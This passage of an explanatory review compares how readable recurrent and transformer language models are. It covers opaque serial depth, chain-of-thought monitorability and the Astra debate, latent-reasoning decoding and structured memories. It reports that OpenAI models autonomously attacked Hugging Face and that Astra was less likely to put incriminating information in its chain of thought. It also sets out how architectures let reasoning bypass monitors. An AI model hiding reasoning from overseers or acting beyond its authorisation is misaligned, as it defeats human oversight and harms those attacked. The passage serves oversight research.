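This is the best evidence that architecture makes little difference to what a model represents, mainly because of the baselines, though it has limits. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Any model that predicts English text would probably need them. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A low correlation could mean that two features represent different things,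 or that they represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. The method can't reliably distinguish these cases, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as unique to one architecture.

The similarity was also weaker for RWKV. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, and RWKV's features had an average of only 0.49 with Pythia's. The corresponding figures for Mamba were 0.68 and 0.74. Without a second RWKV model for comparison, it is hard to know whether RWKV learns more unusual features or its autoencoders were less consistent. Either way, a close match between Mamba and Pythia doesn't mean that every recurrent design would match Pythia as closely.

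A more recent study makes a much bolder claim on weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia. They used 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and took one layer from the middle of each model. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

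J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where either is active)

They counted a feature as aligned if its best match had a J above 0.35, which is a low threshold. Two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens need only 519 in common to pass it. The best match in the study had a J of 0.41, equivalent to 583 tokens in common. So even in the closest pair, more tokens activated only one of the features than activated both. A maximum this low is odd, given how many near-perfect matches Wang and colleagues found for features that respond to a single token. The two studies used different measures, layers and sizes of Pythia, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

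The comparison also had no random baseline, and the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features would have a J of about 0.005 if each were active on 1% of tokens, and 0.33 if each were active on half of them. Picking the best match from many candidates would raise it further. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however small, and didn't report how often their features were active. The best matches for 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features fell between 0.35 and 0.41. Chance overlap between features that are active very often could produce such a narrow range, so the result can't be taken as evidence of shared concepts.

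The comparison was uneven in other ways. Pythia's dictionary had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, which gave every Mamba feature more candidates to match. The Pythia model had 70 million parameters and the Mamba model had 130 million. Nagaraj and colleagues say their cut-offs describe the data and are not absolute standards. They also acknowledge the lack of a baseline and the difference in dictionaries, but these problems still undermine the headline figure.

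They also examined one poorly matched pair. The Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after a time in a table, while the Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in Spanish text. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated details. A smaller dictionary would have the same effect, since it has fewer features to divide the details among, and one pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

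### What the comparisons leave out

The tuned lens, the quirky-model probes and both autoencoder studies read the residual stream. Mamba has one because its developers stacked its recurrent layers like those of a transformer. These studies therefore compare the part of the network that the two designs share.

These tests show that a researcher who moves from Pythia to Mamba can keep using many familiar tools. This matters in practice and counts against the worry that recurrent models would be unreadable. But people who expect an explicit state to be easier to inspect mean h_t, and none of the tests covered features or hidden knowledge in it. Paulo and colleagues recommend trying to extract knowledge from the state as a next step. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that earlier work on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store and update information, or whether they represent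 overlapping concepts.

Using tools from one architecture to study another can also make the two seem more alike than they are. A researcher who rewrites Mamba as attention and then blocks connections will describe the results in terms of connections between tokens. If Mamba also does something that this description captures poorly, such as keeping a running total, the method is unlikely to reveal it. The fixed-point analysis of sentiment classifiers found a line attractor because it began with the update rule. A hidden attention matrix for the same network, if one existed, would have shown that words like "amazing" mattered, but not that there was a line attractor.

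### How much of the difference is effort?

Researchers have put far more work into transformers than into recurrent language models, so today's tools are weak evidence about which design is easier to inspect. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to Mamba or RWKV, with varying success. Newer methods for transformers include natural language autoencoders (2026), which describe a model's activations in words.

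The gap affects even simple projects. Nagaraj and colleagues could download an autoencoder for Pythia but had to train their own for Mamba because they found no robust public one, so their dictionaries differed in size. Some of the uncertainty about whether the two architectures differ therefore comes directly from the unequal effort.

The history of tools for inspecting Mamba suggests that more work on them would help. Hidden attention, MambaLRP and LATIM appeared within about a year, and both later methods clearly beat hidden attention in their developers' own tests, although the architecture hadn't changed. Anyone who had judged Mamba by the earlier tools would have blamed the architecture for the tools' flaws.

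The imbalance sometimes favours recurrent networks, because much of the best evidence for them comes from sentiment classifiers and small controllers, which are simpler than any language model. Transformers also differ a great deal in how easy they are to study. Many recent ones replace each MLP with a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and activate only a few for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the output. An architectural choice can therefore make inspection harder, even if the choice between attention and recurrence turns out to matter less.

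Researchers could extend the quirky-model experiment to separate the effect of research effort from that of architecture. They would train several transformers and several recurrent models of the same size on the same text, then give each a hidden behaviour with a known cause. Teams that didn't know the behaviour would have a fixed amount of time and computing power to find it. Some teams would use only general tools, such as probes and autoencoders. Others could also use tools specific to their model's architecture, such as attention maps for transformers or decay rates and state replacement for Mamba.

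If transformers' advantage shrank as the teams spent more time developing tools for Mamba, it would mostly reflect past effort on transformer tools. If it remained at every budget and across separately trained models, the architecture would be the likelier cause. If recurrent models were easier to diagnose only for the teams allowed to use the explicit state, that would show that the state helps. Equal results for all the teams would support the view that architecture makes little difference. The several training runs are essential because, in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, retraining the same transformer accounted for more of the mismatch between features than additionally switching to Mamba did.

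A smaller experiment by Pitorro and Treviso already isolates one design choice. They removed SiLU from the path into Mamba-2's recurrence, left the recurrence itself unchanged, and continued training the model. The contributions of individual tokens then added up exactly, which removed the approximation error from this kind of inspection. After fine-tuning on translation, the model scored 83.3 on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, only slightly below the 83.6 of a model that had the same extra training but kept SiLU.

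## The case that recurrence hides reasoning

The comparisons of Mamba with transformers concern what a researcher can find inside a network, but companies that run large language models currently rely more on the simpler method of reading a model's chain of thought. The main safety argument against recurrent models is that they don't need to write out their reasoning, because they can carry it forward in their own state. A standard transformer can't reason for long without writing, so overseers can read much of its reasoning.

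### Why a transformer has to write

Inside a transformer, information moves up from one layer to the next and, through attention, forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return from a late layer to an early one only when the model produces a token, which then enters the first layer as new input. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do at most one step per layer. After 60 steps, the model has to put an intermediate result into a token and start again at the first layer. It must do this at least three times before it can answer.

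People can usually read these tokens because pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, so a word in its chain of thought should mean roughly what it would mean to a person. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned that this readability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

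After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to piece together what had happened. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading them was one of the only ways to do so.

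The argument applies only to tasks that need more consecutive steps than the model's layers can perform, so a harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace in the text. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, accepts this but expects many of the most worrying acts, such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model, to require long planning. In a long calculation, the model has to pass its intermediate results through text that people can read, though that text may still be incomplete or dishonest.

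### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. They treat a model's computation as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one simple operation on at most two numbers. The depth of a function f is the length of the longest path through the circuit, using whichever circuit makes that path shortest:

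depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

Opaque serial depth is the greatest circuit depth between one point that a person could read, such as the prompt or a written token, and the next. Only circuits of reasonable size count, because a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and sets negative results to zero (one step). The output takes one step for multiplying and two for adding. The network performs far more than nine operations,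 but most of them happen in parallel.

Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so depth grows slowly with the size of a layer or the length of a text. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest in Google's Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. At the maximum length, the depth is 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the smallest model. These figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable.

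The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) sets three conditions for a point to count. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. The model must still use its original vocabulary at that point, without new symbols or continuous vectors. Finally, no one can have modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

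Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can check these conditions before training starts, which is useful for deciding what to build. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. A low depth on this definition limits how much sequential work a model can do between tokens, but people may still be unable to understand the tokens.

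For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, which makes 5,160 in total. The effect of changing the design varies enormously:

| Change to the 60-layer model | Opaque serial depth |
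|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Eight times as much text | 5,340 |
| Twice the width | 5,400 |
| Each token passes through all the layers twice | 10,320 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors instead of words | 5,160,000 |

If the unmodified model writes 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, its opaque depth is still 5,160, because every token is a readable point. Replacing those tokens with vectors removes the readable points and joins the 1,000 short paths between them into one long path.

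Depths calculated under different rules aren't comparable. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Redwood's detailed calculation gives a depth of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same text length, because Redwood allows more powerful gates and merges more operations. The approximate formula gives 1,976, close to Redwood's detailed result, so it seems accurate enough for comparing designs.

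Redwood also estimates how quickly depth grows as developers build larger transformers. Among open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If those parameters grow with the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. At that rate, depth would take three to four years to double, while running the layers twice doubles it immediately.

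### Linear and nonlinear recurrence

A recurrent network seems to do very badly on this measure. Its state passes from one token to the next without going through the written text, so writing a token doesn't interrupt the path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the longest path through a general recurrent network can include one move per layer and one per token, with each move taking about log₂(width) steps. With the dimensions used above, that makes (60 + 131,072) × 13, or about 1.7 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The same rough calculation gives 1,800 steps for a transformer.

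Mamba escapes most of this because its update is linear. For one entry of the state, write the update as h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t, where b_t is the new input. Two consecutive updates combine into

h_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

which has the same form as a single update. If the first update is 0.5h + 2 and the second is 0.8h + 1, together they are 0.4h + 2.6. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the merged pairs, and so on. It takes 17 rounds to combine all 131,072 updates. This works because a_t and b_t depend on the layer's input and not on its state, so the computer knows them all before it starts.

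In a nonlinear network, the update might be h_t = tanh(a h_{t−1} + b_t), where tanh squashes a number into the range from −1 to 1. Two steps give tanh(a tanh(a h_0 + b_1) + b_2), which generally cannot be rewritten as a single tanh. Each additional token adds a layer of nesting.

The measure uses the shallowest circuit that computes a function, so it doesn't matter that software usually runs Mamba one token at a time when generating text. Redwood Research therefore puts Mamba's depth only moderately above that of a comparable transformer. The same goes for DeltaNet, a layer whose state is a matrix. DeltaNet partly erases what the matrix holds for a given key before writing the new value. Its updates also combine in pairs, but each combination multiplies two matrices and so takes more steps than in Mamba.

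| Design | What the longest opaque path grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer | layers × (log length + log width) |
| Mamba and DeltaNet | as for a transformer, with extra logarithmic factors |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | (layers + length) × log width |
| Looped transformer | loops × the depth of one pass |
| Reasoning in vectors | reasoning steps × the depth of one pass |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no limit from the model's size or text length |

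An explicit state is therefore not enough to hide long reasoning. The model has to be able to apply a nonlinear computation repeatedly to its own results without producing anything readable. The LSTMs and GRUs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, which classify sentiment, can do this at every token, so the networks with the most successful dynamical analyses also have a very high opaque depth. An energy-based model adds depth with every downhill step, because each step passes the candidate answer through the whole energy function again.

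Moonshot's Kimi-K3, an open model that uses a variant of DeltaNet, is an intermediate case. Redwood considers its greater depth somewhat concerning, but probably less concerning than the same depth from stacked layers. This makes sense because combining linear updates takes many steps but performs only a restricted kind of computation.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, shows the measure's weakness more clearly. Each of its 61 layers contains two normalisation procedures that take about 100 steps each, or about 12,200 steps in total. But each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no trained weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Redwood treats this as a flaw in its definition and suggests that a better one might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

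### What greater depth makes possible

The property that keeps a linear recurrence shallow also limits what it can compute. The simplest example is parity, or whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A state with one entry can track parity by starting at 1 and changing sign whenever the input is 1. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final negative value indicates an odd number of 1s. This update is linear, but it has to multiply the state by −1. Mamba's multipliers have the form exp(Δ_t A), which lies between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the state but never reverse its sign.

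Tracking a rearrangement is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number, and the product of those numbers is the same in any order, so the multipliers can't represent the swaps.

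In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba and similar models belong to the same class of shallow circuits as transformers. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no model in this class with a fixed number of layers can track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. A nonlinear recurrent network can do so with one layer. Following chess moves, tracing a program's execution in one's head, and keeping track of who has what in a story make similar demands. The "illusion" in the title is that Mamba looks like a recurrent network but has much the same limits as a transformer.

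Later designs removed some of these limits without giving up linearity. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, allowed multipliers between −1 and 1, which makes parity possible. They applied the same idea to DeltaNet, which multiplies its state by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a key of length one. DeltaNet normally keeps β between 0 and 1. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix is

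I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges two entries, just as a person swaps two cups. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a layer that applies several such matrices per token can follow all of them. *DeltaProduct* (2025) takes this approach.

These additions add relatively little opaque depth, because the matrices can still be combined in pairs. A linear recurrent model can therefore track more of the world than Mamba does without becoming capable of very long hidden reasoning. An overseer probably has little reason to worry about a model that tracks the positions of five cups without writing them down.

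Other problems appear to require a long sequence of steps however the work is arranged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general. A transformer would have to write down intermediate steps of such a plan, at least on large enough problems, whereas a nonlinear recurrent network might not. Planning is also the reasoning that overseers most want to read. The extra power that makes nonlinear recurrence attractive for hard problems thus also allows a model to work on them without writing down its steps.

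This argument concerns what a model could do, but a trained model may use only a fraction of its depth and may never learn to plan in its state. Complexity theory deals with problems whose size grows without limit, so it can't by itself predict how much of its reasoning a particular model will leave out of its text.

### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a technique that would make less of the model's thinking visible. Kahn describes the technique as recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on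 architectural changes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, confirms that monitorability fell from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and reported that it was better aligned than Sol overall. The overview doesn't attribute the decline to the architecture or to any other cause.

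Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 does not rule this out, because Redwood thinks that OpenAI's more recent models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, even though it is less than twice as deep as GPT-4.

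Staff at OpenAI disagree. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes Tomek Korbak, who then worked there, as attributing the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture. The commentary's author doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. One piece of evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that Astra, without a chain of thought, can do mathematical tasks that take people up to about 30 minutes. The author would have expected five to nine minutes from its general ability. The institute cautioned that the model might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate the estimate.

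*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a broader analysis that OpenAI published in November, found that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, which means the original model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

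The link with perplexity suggests that avoiding recurrence will not be enough to keep reasoning visible. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better can do more work without writing it out. An ordinary transformer can therefore need less text over time even at the same depth, because it learns to do more in each layer. Looping would reduce the need for text further.

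Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these influences yet. The obvious test is to train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with the loop and one without, and compare what reasoning each leaves out of its text. Until someone publishes such a comparison, Astra is reasonable evidence that monitorability can fall quickly, but weak evidence about how much recurrence contributes to the fall.

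Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about what might follow. A company that already loops its layers twice could loop them more times, and competitors could copy the technique. Developers of a standard transformer have to add and train more layers to gain depth, whereas some looped designs let developers choose the number of passes when they run the model.

### Can anyone read reasoning that isn't in words?

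The loss of written text would matter much less if researchers could reliably decode a model's hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether they could do this for two designs that reason in vectors. Coconut uses the final-layer vector at one position directly as the next input, where an ordinary model would choose a word. CODI does the same but first passes the vector through a small extra network. The researchers built each design on GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and on a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion. Every model used six vectors, called latent steps, in place of written reasoning.

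Dilgren and Wiegreffe began by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost never needed any of the latent steps, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of theirs. Earlier researchers had credited Coconut's good results on these problems to a parallel search through many possibilities. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer with or without latent steps, the advantage almost disappeared, so the good results probably came from the training.

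School arithmetic did require the latent steps. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each latent vector into the ten vocabulary items it most resembled. In a Coconut model built on GPT-2, the top item was 30, then 40, then 70 at successive points in the reasoning.

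They then searched for complete solutions in this way across the whole test set. The table shows how often they found one when the model's answer was right:

| What counts as finding the solution | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Every number must appear in the latent steps | 65% | 8–17% |
| Numbers in the question may also supply part of a step | 93% | 65–71% |

Solutions taken at random from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five chances and the looser rule, so the vectors do contain information about the particular problem. But three of the four models mostly stored results, such as 30, rather than the numbers that produced them, and none of the four reliably stored the operation. An investigator who finds 30 therefore has to infer that it came from 10 × 3.

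A second method did not require the solution in advance. The researchers guessed which calculation a latent step represented, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2, this confirmed a full set of steps for 93% of correct answers when one of three such changes had to match the prediction, and 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. A missing explanation is therefore a useful warning of a possible mistake, but the cases an overseer most needs to understand are also the hardest to read.

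Model size may matter too. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model reduced the share of confirmed solutions by up to 49 percentage points, but the same move changed CODI's share by at most 8. Two designs at two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions. In Coconut, latent steps gradually replaced the words, while CODI learned to imitate a model that used words. It is therefore unsurprising that their vectors still resemble words. If a model learned to reason in vectors during pretraining, its training would do less to preserve that resemblance. The models also gained little from reasoning in vectors. On arithmetic, the Llama model scored 59.4% when it wrote its reasoning, 56.0% with CODI and 35.7% with Coconut.

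Decoding a number doesn't prove that the model uses it, so researchers have also intervened on latent steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) applied activation patching and probes to CODI on calculations in which each step depends on the previous result. The model formed the intermediate results on the shortest problems, but on longer ones it followed only part of the sequence. This supports the idea that a small latent reasoner can work through recognisable steps. It also suggests that such models don't yet do the long silent reasoning that critics fear, which makes them an easy test for these tools.

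Looped transformers pose a different difficulty, because no single vector replaces a written step. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in many of the models it covers, each layer in the loop settles towards its own fixed point, so the vector at a token goes through the same cycle on every pass. In these models, an investigator who understands one pass largely understands the later ones, and can again use the fixed-point methods for recurrent networks. But the repetition also means that the later passes add little new reasoning. A loop that kept making progress on a hard problem would have to keep changing its state, so the regularity would help less there.

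Attempts to decode intermediate answers from such loops have been less successful. *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (Lu et al., 2025) found little evidence of readable steps in a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, and the results varied with the layer and the decoding method.

Researchers at Google DeepMind are more optimistic about DiffusionGemma, which repeatedly revises a whole text and passes vectors along with the words. According to Redwood Research, they argue that they can often tell what those vectors encode. Redwood welcomes the work but doubts that methods for interpreting the vectors will fully replace the chain of thought, and expects these methods to work less well in larger models.

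The evidence so far favors the critics on large models. Decoding succeeds when the task is simple, the steps are few and training has tied the vectors to words. A model that reasoned silently for thousands of steps would probably meet none of these conditions. Latent reasoning can still be readable, though, and developers who want it could try to keep the vectors tied to words during training.

### Proposals for disclosure

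Disputes like the one over Astra are hard to resolve because AI companies keep their architectures secret. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to release three kinds of information.

Companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth, which they could state as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way, to reveal little about the design. An outside evaluator would verify the report without seeing the architecture, possibly through employee interviews and a channel for whistleblowers. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon before a company has built products on it.

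Companies would also publish what they know about how easily people can monitor these models and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, perhaps every six months.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that enable much more hidden reasoning. It would explain how the company identifies such architectures, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. OpenAI has made a looser commitment. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company promises not to let monitoring get worse past a certain point unless it finds other ways to show that its models' alignment generalises. The commentary calls this promise vague.

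Such a policy would be incomplete if it were based on depth alone. Depth doesn't capture the gains that draganover describes, in which a model does more within the same number of layers, and draganover wants companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning. Depth is also a poor measure of what happens when models exchange vectors instead of messages, because sharing part of a key–value cache may add few steps but pass on a lot of unreadable information. Redwood Research asks companies to describe such communication separately.

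Even so, a verified figure would have helped with Astra. Many critics moderated their views when they read Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, which is an informal version of the proposed report. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more informative, because OpenAI measured the decline against Sol.

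## Can a whole algorithm be read from a structured memory?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode the intermediate results of a model that reasons in vectors. But to recover the algorithm from a list of results such as 30, 40 and 70, an investigator also has to find out how the network gets from one to the next. Finding those steps should be easier if the memory has a layout that a person can follow. Some networks keep items in numbered slots, and others add them together in a matrix. One network that plays a puzzle game keeps its plans on a grid that matches the board, and researchers have worked out much of its planning procedure from its weights.

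### Numbered slots

In 2016, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published the Differentiable Neural Computer, a neural network attached to a separate memory. The memory M is a table, and each row is a slot that holds one vector. At every step the network, or controller, produces a write weighting w with a number between 0 and 1 for each slot, an erase vector e and a new vector v. Slot i then changes by the rule

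M_t(i) = M_{t−1}(i) ⊙ (1 − w_t(i) e_t) + w_t(i) v_t

To read, the controller produces a second weighting r and receives the weighted sum Σ_i r_t(i) M_t(i).

If the write weighting w is 1 for slot 7 and 0 for all the others, and every entry of the erase vector e is 1, the step replaces the contents of slot 7 and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. If a later read weighting is concentrated on slot 7, the network is using that item again. An investigator can record both weightings to see when items are stored and read, without training a probe. Graves and colleagues did this for networks that first received the connections of a graph, such as an underground map, and then had to follow a route through it.

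A record of the read and write weightings shows where the network stored something and when it read it back. It doesn't show what the stored vector means, which still has to be decoded, or why the controller chose a particular slot, because the controller is typically an LSTM with its own hidden state. The weightings can also spread across several slots. A read that puts 0.5 on each of two slots returns the average of their contents, and the more often this happens, the harder the record is to follow.

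### Pairs added together in a matrix

Linear attention stores pairs of keys and values, as ordinary attention does, but adds them all into one matrix S of fixed size:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

If the keys have length one and the query equals an earlier key k_j, the output is

S k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i

The first term is the value paired with k_j. The rest is interference from the other pairs, and it generally disappears only if their keys are at right angles to k_j.

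Two entries are enough to show the effect. Storing the value 2 under the key (1, 0) adds (2, 0) to the memory, and storing 5 under (0.6, 0.8) adds (3, 4), so the memory holds (5, 4). Reading with the first key then returns 5 instead of 2, and reading with the second returns 6.2 instead of 5.

DeltaNet reduces this problem with the delta rule, which first checks what the memory already returns for the new key and then adds only the difference:

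S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

With β = 1, the first pair again gives (2, 0). This memory returns 1.2 for the second key, which is 3.8 too low, so the rule adds 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and the memory becomes (4.28, 3.04).

| How the memory was formed | Memory | Output for (1, 0); correct value 2 | Output for (0.6, 0.8); correct value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.2 |
| Delta rule, each pair once | (4.28, 3.04) | 4.28 | 5 |
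| Exact solution | (2, 4.75) | 2 | 5 |

The newer value is now exact, but the older one is still wrong. A memory that returns both values correctly exists, and the delta rule would approach it if the same two pairs kept recurring. Each further round would cut the error on the older value to 36% of its previous size, but text seldom repeats pairs this way.

One advantage of the delta rule for inspection is that anyone with access to the model can compute the correction v_t − S_{t−1} k_t at every token. This correction, which was 3.8 in the example, measures how far the new value is from the one the memory would have returned for the same key.

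The contents of the matrix are much harder to recover. The memory (5, 4) could also have come from storing 5 under (1, 0) and 4 under (0, 1), with no interference. To tell the two histories apart, an investigator needs a record of the keys, which grows with the text. Real memories are larger but also more crowded. Two random keys of 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so after 128 pairs of similar size, the interference is roughly as large as the stored value. The Mamba study recovered a clean table of memorised pairs from a state partly because the researchers had chosen the symbols themselves.

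### A Sokoban network with its plans on a grid

Slots and matrices help an investigator find out what a network has stored. The best example of finding out what procedure a network follows comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban well only by trial and error. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

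*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to show that the state of such a network contains a plan. For each square, a probe could read whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate. They also added the probes' vectors to the state to make the network choose the longer of two routes. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors.

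Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could do without the probes. Their network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. The state of a layer consists of 32 maps, or channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the 10 × 10 board. That makes 96 channels and 9,600 numbers. (The layers also carry a second set of numbers of the same size, but these matter much less.) The researchers looked at every channel while the network played and compared it with what happened later in the game:

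| What the channel tracks | Channels |
|---|---|
| Squares from which a box will move in a given direction | 20 |
| Squares from which the player will move in a given direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows hold the plan. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. Anyone can plot these values on the board and see the intended path. Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, and the network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels the next 10 to 50. After the first push, the second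 plan moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

To test whether the network relied on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

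They also edited channels to make the player take a different move from the one the network had chosen. The table compares the results with edits based on earlier researchers' probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
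| Player-path channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Directions from a probe for player moves | 20.7% |

The channels behind the 99.7% feed the output layer almost directly, so controlling them is close to choosing the move by hand. The 86.3% for box paths is better evidence that the network acts on its plan. The player-path channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves that push one, which may explain their low figure. The probes did worse in both cases, probably because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

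### Reading the procedure from the weights

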